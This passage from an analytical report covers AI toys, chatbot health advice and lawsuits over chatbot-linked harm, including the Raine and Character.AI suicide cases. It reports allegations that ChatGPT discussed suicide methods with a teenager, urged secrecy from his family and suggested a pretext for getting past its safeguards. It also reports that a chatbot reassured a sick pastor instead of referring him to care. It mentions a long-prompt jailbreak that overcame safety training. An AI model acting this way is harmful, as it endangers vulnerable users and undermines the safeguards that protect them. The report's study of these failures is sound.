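Toy sellers also use age labels that conflict with their advertising. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found toys labelled for ages 13 and up whose advertising featured children aged three to eight. In November 2026, a coalition of more than 155 child-safety groups and experts found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many of the listings promoted toys for three-year-olds but showed an age setting of 16 to 18. Such a setting does little to narrow a toy's stated use, because the stated use also includes what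 the sales material says.

### Bans in New York and California

New York lawmakers chose to ban toys with built-in AI chatbots for five years rather than wait for better safeguards. The law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in November 2026, prohibits making, distributing or selling stuffed animals, dolls and robots in the state if they use the internet to hold conversations with children. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) reports that the law takes effect 90 days after signing, which means late February 2027, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

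Similarly, California has considered a bill for a four-year moratorium on the sale and development of such toys, according to a letter published by the California State Senate (2026). *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) reports that restrictions on sales for children under 16 will begin on 1 January.

Under a ban, nobody has to decide which conversations with a toy are foreseeable, but New York then treats the improved Kumma the same as the Alilo bunny. Supporters can reply that PIRG's tests measure what a toy says in an afternoon and can't measure how years of talking to one affect a child. That seems a better argument for a temporary ban than the explicit conversations, which FoloToy apparently stopped.

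### What to ask a supplier

Tessa's question-and-answer feature and Kumma's language model were both components of unknown provenance. Annex C of the IEC's usability standard relies on a track record that a new model lacks, so the deployer has to get what information it can from the supplier and test for the rest.

The supplier knows how it trained and tested the model, which failures it has seen and what it plans to change. The deployer knows who the users are and what could hurt them. NEDA understood that calorie targets were dangerous but not that Tessa could generate them, and Cass was in the opposite position, at least if its staff had no training in eating disorders. A deployer should therefore tell the supplier about its users and ask at least these questions:

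- Can the supplier change the model or add features without the deployer's approval, and how much notice will it give?
- Which groups of users do the supplier's terms exclude, and has it tested the model for the group that will use this product?
- Which failures does it already know about, particularly in long conversations?
- Can the deployer stay on a fixed version, and for how long?
- What happens to the product if the supplier withdraws access?

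The answers belong in the contract. NEDA and Cass disagreed after the event about whether their contract covered generative AI. A clause requiring written approval for any new way of producing replies would have narrowed that disagreement. If a large supplier won't negotiate, small deployers should assume that the model can change at any time and rely more on their own controls, such as filters and limits on conversation length.

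### What to test, and when to test again

A deployer's tests should concentrate on what the supplier is least likely to have covered. For NEDA, that meant questions from people with eating disorders, and its helpline volunteers could have supplied hundreds of real examples. For FoloToy, it meant the things children say to a toy, tested in both minute-long and hour-long conversations with adults playing the child. Because replies vary, testers need to repeat each serious conversation several times.

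Several kinds of change call for a retest, and not all of them come from the supplier.

| Change | Example | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier adds a feature | Cass lets Tessa generate answers | Open questions about food, weight and getting help |
| The deployer changes the model | FoloToy stops using GPT-4o | Every scenario that could cause serious harm, in short and long conversations |
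| Users can choose the model | Kumma's owners can select Mistral | The same scenarios on every model in the menu |
| The audience changes | NEDA promotes Tessa while closing its helpline | Questions that people used to bring to the helpline |

A supplier may also update a model without changing its name or telling anyone. A deployer can watch for this by running a small, fixed set of conversations every day and comparing the replies with earlier ones. This will reveal some changes in old behaviour, but it can easily miss a new ability. If NEDA had rerun Tessa's eight scripted conversations after the upgrade, they might all have passed, because someone had to type a question outside the script to find the weight-loss advice.

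## Health questions put to general assistants

OpenAI sells its models to other companies, but it also offers ChatGPT directly to the public, which makes it both model supplier and deployer. For years its terms discouraged people from using ChatGPT for medical advice, but enormous numbers of people used it that way. In 2026 OpenAI released features made for health questions, but kept the statement in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

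### How many people ask

In January 2026, OpenAI reported that roughly 200 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users asked about health care each week, and that more than 40 million did so each day. More than half used it to check or explore symptoms, according to Gizmodo's *More than 40 million people use ChatGPT daily for healthcare advice*. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) clarified in a correction that the 40 million figure is global. Two days after its first report, OpenAI gave a weekly figure of more than 230 million, which included questions about wellness (Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026)). All of these figures come from OpenAI, and its totals do not separate questions about vitamins from questions about chest pain.

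A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026 found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15%, or about 40 million people, use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

Earlier polls produced lower figures, but their questions differed, so the results don't show a clear trend. About two in ten adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, according to a Pew survey in October 2025, and about three in ten had sought it from AI in the past year, according to a February 2026 poll by the health-research organisation KFF (The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026)). About eight in ten had asked a doctor or other health professional.

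KFF (2026) found that health care costs and access lead many users, particularly younger ones, to turn to chatbots. In a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, 27% of recent users said they had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not pay (HealthDay, *One in Four Use AI for Health Information*, 2026). Time of day may matter too. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analyses ChatGPT conversations that volunteers shared, found that health is the main subject of one conversation in ten. The share peaks at about one in eight around 5 and 6 am, when few clinics are open.

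Nobody could now call this behaviour hard to predict. The open question is whether it is still misuse.

### What OpenAI's terms have prohibited

OpenAI's usage policies of March 2023 prohibited using its models to tell people whether they had a health condition or how to treat one. The company explained that it had not fine-tuned the models to provide medical information. In January 2024 it replaced the ban with a narrower rule that barred developers from providing tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and users knew that AI was involved.

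The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, which applies to everyone, prohibits "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The policies also bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in medicine, among other areas, without human review. It isn't clear whether the first rule covers a man who asks about his own rash, or only someone who passes the answer on to others as advice. ChatGPT would still answer him in either case. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would work as before and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability.

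Some lawyers defend terms like these. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their doctor. That is reasonable, but a company that prohibits a use in its policies while building a product that readily carries it out has done very little to prevent it.

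OpenAI's current *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that the company does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating health conditions.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a dedicated health feature on 7 January. Users could connect medical records, wearable devices and wellness apps, then ask about test results, diets and exercise or prepare for an appointment. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026), the feature was not meant to give formal diagnoses and was at first available only through a waiting list. Futurism called the caveat that it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" self-defeating and predicted that people would use it for those purposes.

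On 23 July OpenAI began offering the feature, now called Health in ChatGPT, to American adults on the web and on iPhones. The company suggested using it to get a plain-language explanation of a visit note, follow lab results over time, or weigh the options a doctor had discussed (Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). In November it extended the feature to Android and Mac, among other platforms (Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026)).

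OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) goes further than the suggested uses. It describes using people's data to send them "proactive updates", for example when the software detects a new health trend. It also describes making ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant".

### When a discouraged use becomes an intended one

Misuse does not become intended use just because it is common. If every owner of a glucose meter shared lancets, the maker would have a serious problem, but sharing would still be against the instructions. Intended use depends on the maker's documents and advertising, so it changes only when the maker does something, such as advertising the use, building a feature for it, or measuring and publicising how well the product performs it.

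OpenAI has made answering some health questions part of ChatGPT's stated use. This included explaining lab results by January 2026 at the latest, when the company explicitly offered it. If ChatGPT explains a result wrongly, it has malfunctioned during correct use.

Diagnosis is less clear, because OpenAI still excludes it and because explaining a result is very hard to distinguish from diagnosing. Suppose a woman connects her records and asks what an HbA1c of 6.8% means. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, and doctors generally diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above, usually after a second test. A useful explanation has to mention that threshold, which tells her that she probably has diabetes. OpenAI can say that it only explained a number, but to her the explanation is no different from a diagnosis.

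OpenAI's position does have something to be said for it. Medical encyclopaedias also list symptoms and thresholds without diagnosing anybody, and a chatbot that refused every such question would fail the people who can't pay for a doctor. Among the health users in Pew's survey, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% found it somewhat helpful. (They were rating helpfulness, though, and few of them could have checked whether the answers were right.)

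ISO requires a maker to consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse in a risk analysis, so a deployer in OpenAI's position should analyse questions about symptoms as fully as questions about lab results. Whether a use is labelled intended or misuse matters much more to a regulator than it does for the risk analysis.

### Why ChatGPT is not treated as a medical device

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on whether its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Devices face much stricter rules than ordinary software, as The Verge noted in its coverage of ChatGPT Health, and their makers may have to run clinical trials. The sentence in OpenAI's terms therefore both cautions users and serves as the basis for keeping ChatGPT outside these rules. The FDA does not appear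 to have challenged it.

The FDA doesn't have to accept a company's own account of what its product is for. Its regulation on intended use refers to "objective intent", which the agency can infer from advertising, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it does not advertise. Since 2021 the regulation has said that such knowledge is not enough by itself to establish intent when health professionals use an authorised device for an unapproved purpose. ChatGPT is not an authorised device, and most people checking their symptoms are not health professionals, so this exception does not seem to help OpenAI.

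Congress has also exempted some health software from the definition. One exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, which would include most advice on workouts. Another covers software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if it does not analyse medical images or certain signals, and if the professionals can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

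OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product for medical organisations, follow this second exemption closely. Customers must exercise independent professional judgment and not rely "primarily or solely" on the output, and they may not use the product to analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. The exemption does not cover software that makes such recommendations to patients. The consumer product therefore relies more on the claim that it is not for diagnosis or treatment, even though its users are the least able to check an answer.

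If the FDA treated the consumer product as a device, OpenAI would probably have to identify the critical tasks, such as deciding whether to call an ambulance, and watch ordinary people carry them out.

### Sodium bromide instead of salt

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an American emergency department and said his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His doctors eventually diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the normal upper limit. He recovered over three weeks.

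In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, doctors describe a patient with bromism, or bromide poisoning. The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice concerned sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He had read in ChatGPT's answers that bromide can replace chloride, though the doctors thought this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

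The doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish what the man asked or what ChatGPT replied. They inferred from the timeline that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test makes the man's account plausible but can't confirm it, because replies vary and depend on what the user wrote earlier.

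Without the log, nobody can tell from the published evidence which type of use this was. If the man asked only what can replace chloride, he left out the crucial fact that he meant to eat the replacement. That would be a use error, and a chatbot that gave a chemistry answer would have done roughly what he asked. If he did mention his diet, the reply was a malfunction. He might also have received a clear warning and ignored it.

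The rest of the analysis depends less on the missing log. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the company pointed to its terms, including a line telling users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. It also said its safety teams train the products to prompt people to seek such advice. OpenAI could have used a better control for this case by having the model ask what the substance is for whenever a substitute might end up in food.

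An analyst listing what people ask about diet would certainly have included requests for a salt substitute, since doctors tell many patients to eat less salt. With a little more thought, the analyst could have added a user who designs his own extreme diet. The analyst is unlikely to have guessed bromide, but didn't need to, because an assistant can ask "do you plan to eat this?" about any chemical.

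This is a single case, and says nothing about how often such things happen.

### The Oxford-led trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) offers much stronger evidence, because it reports a randomised study with a control group and full transcripts. The study recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

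The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each had to consult a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. For each scenario, they had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. The study continued until every group had produced 600 responses.

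The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how often each model named at least one relevant condition when given the whole scenario and when in conversation with a participant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
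| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants did far worse than the models. In every model group, fewer than 34.5% of answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the best course of action. The control group of 301 people gave the best course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

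On their own, the models did well at identifying medical conditions but less well at choosing the best course of action, which they did in 56.3% of cases on average. Even a participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place for care.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks. OpenAI says its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions and to direct people to a professional when needed, according to Axios. Fierce Healthcare reports the company's claim that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a test of difficult health tasks. More follow-up questions would address one of the main failures in the trial, but better benchmark scores would not show that users do better. Participants in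 the trial sometimes scored below 20% while using models that scored over 80% on matching exam questions.

Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real people. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its scores on individual scenarios had no relationship to theirs. A deployer that tests a health chatbot only on simulated users will probably overestimate how well it works with real ones.

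The trial has limits. Participants were healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms, without the fear or pain that might make a real patient more or less careful. The scenarios covered common conditions. The findings are good evidence of how people used three 2024 models in this kind of exercise, and a strong reason to repeat the trial with current models.

### Details left out and advice not recognised

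The trial's figures show fairly precisely where the failures occurred. Out of 100 scenarios, the models would have named a relevant condition in about 95 when working alone, but in about 69 when talking with participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in their answers in fewer than 35. Roughly 26 cases were lost because the model never got the information or misread it, and at least another 34 were lost between the model's reply and the participant's answer.

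The earlier loss is partly a use error of omission. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. Someone with a headache may not mention that the pain came on within seconds, because they don't know that this detail separates an ordinary headache from a possible bleed in the brain. In the FDA's terms this is a failure of cognition, and telling users to "provide complete information" would do little to prevent it. Doctors ask about such details because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter.

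The later loss is larger and harder to fix. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants did hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant judged the advice by its tone, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

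Some failures were malfunctions that no user could have prevented. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. To catch both kinds of failure, an analysis has to examine use error, such as omissions, as well as the model's accuracy.

These kinds of failure suggest different controls. To reduce omissions, a deployer could design the product to ask a few fixed questions before it answers anything about a new symptom: how suddenly it began, how bad it is and what came with it. This limits what users can enter, much as Pak'nSave's list of ingredients did, but only while they answer those questions. To help users recognise good advice, the product could begin its reply with a single recommended action and put the possible explanations underneath. Neither control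 can be considered proven until it has been tested with users.

Such a trial can be small. The FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each user group. If about 65% of users fail to name a relevant condition, the chance that all 15 succeed is less than one in a million, so a company that had tested one of these chatbots with 15 members of the public would almost certainly have seen the problem.

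### Disclaimers that disappeared

The easiest control to add is a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor, but chatbots have largely stopped including it. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) searched for disclaimers in replies to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images from models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers to the questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. For the images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

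The study counted a reply as containing a warning only if it acknowledged that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. A reply that only told someone to go to hospital at once would not have counted, although it would help the patient more than a disclaimer. The study also did not test whether readers acted on the warnings.

There are good reasons to doubt that they would. In the trial, participants often failed to take up a correct diagnosis the model had given them, and a standard sentence at the end of the reply is unlikely to have more effect. People soon stop reading a notice that looks the same under a question about sunscreen and one about chest pain. Advice to see a doctor also does little for the 14% of recent users who told Gallup they couldn't afford one. Some people, like the patient who shares his lancets, may understand a warning and still ignore it.

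A specific warning is information for safety in the IEC's sense, while a general disclaimer mainly protects the company. "Sodium bromide is poisonous if you eat it regularly" would have given the man in the bromide case a fact he apparently lacked, when he was choosing what to buy. He had some training in nutrition and had already decided to experiment on himself, so "This is not medical advice" would have given him nothing he could use.

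So the decline in disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues measured is probably less of a loss than it appears, if something better has replaced them. Their study doesn't show whether it has. A deployer that wants to rely on warnings of either kind should produce data showing that the warnings change what people do, as device makers must.

### A pastor's lawsuit

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. The case concerns warnings that allegedly faded during use. Winters alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that this led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His claims include negligence and the "unauthorized practice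 of medicine", according to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026).

*A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that Winters had asked the chatbot about dizzy spells, one of which forced him to stop mid-sermon. Over time the chatbot allegedly stopped recommending a doctor. It told him the symptoms were "not something dangerous" and that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". He spent weeks in a recliner before he was hospitalised in July 2025.

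None of this has been proved. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment (MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026)). Winters' lawyer, Matthew Bergman, said a physician who gave the same advice would be guilty of malpractice. A month earlier, Florida had filed its own suit, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, among other harms (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

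If the allegations are accurate, the product's stated use counts against Winters, since the terms excluded diagnosis and OpenAI had not yet launched its health feature. But it was highly predictable that someone would ask about a worrying symptom and keep asking while it lasted, so it would be hard to call this abnormal use. If, as he alleges, the chatbot had stopped advising him to see a doctor, Winters was not defying a safeguard.

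OpenAI publicly warned in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. That was a month after Winters went to hospital, so the warning can't count as earlier evidence unless the company already knew of the problem. But a team could have foreseen the scenario without the warning. Illnesses can last for weeks, and a team that listed the ways people rely on health advice would have included someone who comes back every day with the same complaint. It could then have tested whether the chatbot recommended a doctor as firmly on the twentieth day as on the first.

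## Suicide and the misuse defence: Raine v. OpenAI and Garcia v. Character Technologies

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI answered that he had misused the product. Ten months earlier, Megan Garcia had brought a similar suit in Florida against Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who used its companion app, Character.AI. No court has decided whether either company was responsible, and most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the parties.

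### What the Raines allege

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork, according to the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC. He asked about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and the rules for teenage drivers. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and numb, and then that he thought about suicide. The Raines allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed methods with him from January 2025, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note.

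Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to lawsuit figures reported by Fortune (2025). OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources but often did not.

The Raines' legal argument is mainly about design. They point to two changes in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed it to give users who brought up self-harm space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

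The timing doesn't prove the change caused the increase, since Adam may have written more because he was getting worse. The instruction to keep listening is also defensible in itself, because a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. The Raines' stronger point is that OpenAI told the model to stay in the conversation without making sure its responses would remain safe.

The suit includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family wants damages, mandatory age verification, parental controls, and conversations that end automatically when a user discusses suicide methods.

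### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, Adam's death resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

OpenAI relied on several of its terms. PC Gamer reported that users must follow usage policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. They also may not bypass ChatGPT's safeguards, and an FAQ page warns them to check its output before relying on it (*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). Users under 18 need a parent's permission.

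OpenAI's argument about causation is more substantial. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI concluded that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death.

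The two sides' numbers are compatible. If ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and pointed to help about 100 times, it pointed to help roughly once for every thirteen mentions, although the parties may count differently. Neither total shows what ChatGPT said in the conversations that mattered most. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal and said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's original complaint had quoted them selectively. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them under seal.

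Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). The word "misuse" drew most of the public anger, but a company normally lists in its answer every defence it may want later, because it can lose any it leaves out. The list is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would emphasise at trial.

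### Misuse in American product law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. In California, a product's design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use or misuse it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Foreseeable misuse is similarly part of the test for a defect under the EU's Product Liability Directive. Under another California test, the company must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

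Misuse is also a defence, but a narrow one. Under California's standard jury instruction, the company must prove that someone misused the product in a way "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and that the misuse should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Standing on a kitchen chair to reach a shelf would not meet this test, but using the chair to hold up a car during repairs might.

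The instruction applies to misuse that happens after a product has left the company's possession. This suits a product like a chair, but ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, where the company can monitor, change or stop it. OpenAI can still argue that a user misused the service, but it is harder to call the misuse unforeseeable if the company's software was flagging it at the time.

If the defence fails, the user's conduct can still reduce the damages. The California Supreme Court extended comparative fault, which divides responsibility by percentage, to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). If a jury awarded $1 million and found the user 30% at fault, the company would pay $700,000. California juries compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience. In Florida, where Garcia sued, a 2023 law generally bars any recovery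 by a person more than 50% at fault for their own harm.

Dividing fault is particularly uncomfortable in a suicide case, because a jury may have to treat a symptom of illness as carelessness. American courts have often avoided this by asking whether the suicide was an independent act that broke the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that someone who negligently causes another person's mental distress can be liable for that person's suicide only if the person could not control the impulse. This test makes Adam's history before he used ChatGPT important to OpenAI's case, and the alleged effect of the conversations important to his parents' case.

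OpenAI may also argue that it had no duty to prevent a suicide. The California Supreme Court held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no such duty. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively helped their son end his life, rather than merely failing to stop him.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault.

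### The limited force of terms of use

Terms of use add little to a misuse defence. Strict liability doesn't depend on a contract, and the California Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964) that a car dealer could not avoid it by limiting its contractual responsibility to the buyer. Minors can also cancel most contracts they make.

A prohibition can hurt the company's case, because it is evidence that the company anticipated the use. OpenAI would have had little reason to ban using ChatGPT for self-harm if it had not expected people to try. The ban is also useless as a safety warning, because a suicidal person would not learn of any new danger from reading it.

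The term against bypassing safeguards gives OpenAI a stronger argument, since someone who deliberately works around a refusal knows that the product is not supposed to answer. OpenAI says Adam did this. But *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT itself had suggested the pretext he used. If so, his conduct was very different from that of a user who works persistently to defeat every control. It is predictable that a teenager will follow a chatbot's suggestion, and a deployer can test whether its product makes such suggestions.

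### What OpenAI knew before April 2025

Some of the most quoted evidence in this case appeared only after Adam's death, so it cannot show what OpenAI should have predicted.

The general risk was well known by then. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 listed advice or encouragement for self-harm among the harms the company had tested for. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company had trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions. Its May 2024 Model Spec included guidance on responding to suicidal users. Garcia's lawsuit made international news in October 2024. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research that linked heavier daily use of ChatGPT with more loneliness and emotional dependence, although it could not show clearly which caused which.

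OpenAI's warning about long conversations came later, on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. It said that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules after many more messages.

OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about this problem but did not say when. A public hint had come in April 2024, when researchers at Anthropic showed that a very long prompt full of invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests could overcome the model's safety training. That deliberate attack was very different from a teenager confiding in a chatbot for months, but it was a good reason to test whether length alone could weaken a safeguard. OpenAI's internal records may show whether it ran such tests before April 2025.

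### About 1.2 million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Dataconomy, 2025), so this comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

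OpenAI called this an initial estimate that might change materially. Such conversations are rare, so a detector that finds most of them will also raise some false alarms. Even if three in four of these users were false alarms, 300,000 real cases would remain. The figure also describes a period six months after Adam's death. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users in March 2025, and the same rate would have produced an estimate of about 750,000.

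It is very hard to call behaviour on this scale "highly extraordinary". OpenAI could correctly reply that its defence concerns only users who get round safeguards to obtain help with suicide, and that the 0.15% does not count them. But a company that expects hundreds of thousands of suicidal users should also expect some of them to ask again after a refusal, particularly if they talk to the chatbot every day.

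The same post gives some evidence of improvement. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated tests rated 91% of the updated GPT-5 model's responses as compliant with its policies, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. The company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI chose these cases because they were likely to cause failures, so the remaining failure rate is a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, which suggests that even experts don't share a single standard for a good answer.

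These results show that OpenAI could improve the safeguards by October 2025, but not how much of that improvement it could have made in April. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates in May 2026 to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually. Testers face a separate problem in finding such rare conversations before a product launches.

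### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters, including ones made by other users. Sewell Setzer began using it in April 2023 and died in February 2024. His mother alleges that he became emotionally attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones*, that the app engaged him in sexual conversations, and that it failed to respond properly when he mentioned suicide. PolitiFact reported that Character Technologies, which makes the app, denied the allegations.

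The company and its co-defendants asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of it. She held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

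Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law emphasised that Judge Conway had kept the company's two founders in the case, along with claims that Google had helped the company while knowing of the harms. Their summary is partisan, and the ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

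Conway's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a defect in the app, or to a character's opinion about love, which is expression. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user. The chatbot's words are expression, but the company's training and instructions produce them, and a tendency to agree with whatever a user feels looks much more like a design fault than an idea. The California court in Raine will have to consider a similar question, but it is not bound by her answer.

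In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered whether Sewell had misused the app.

By then the company had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced the ban in October 2025, and the ban took full effect on 25 November. Minors could still use other features, such as making guided stories.

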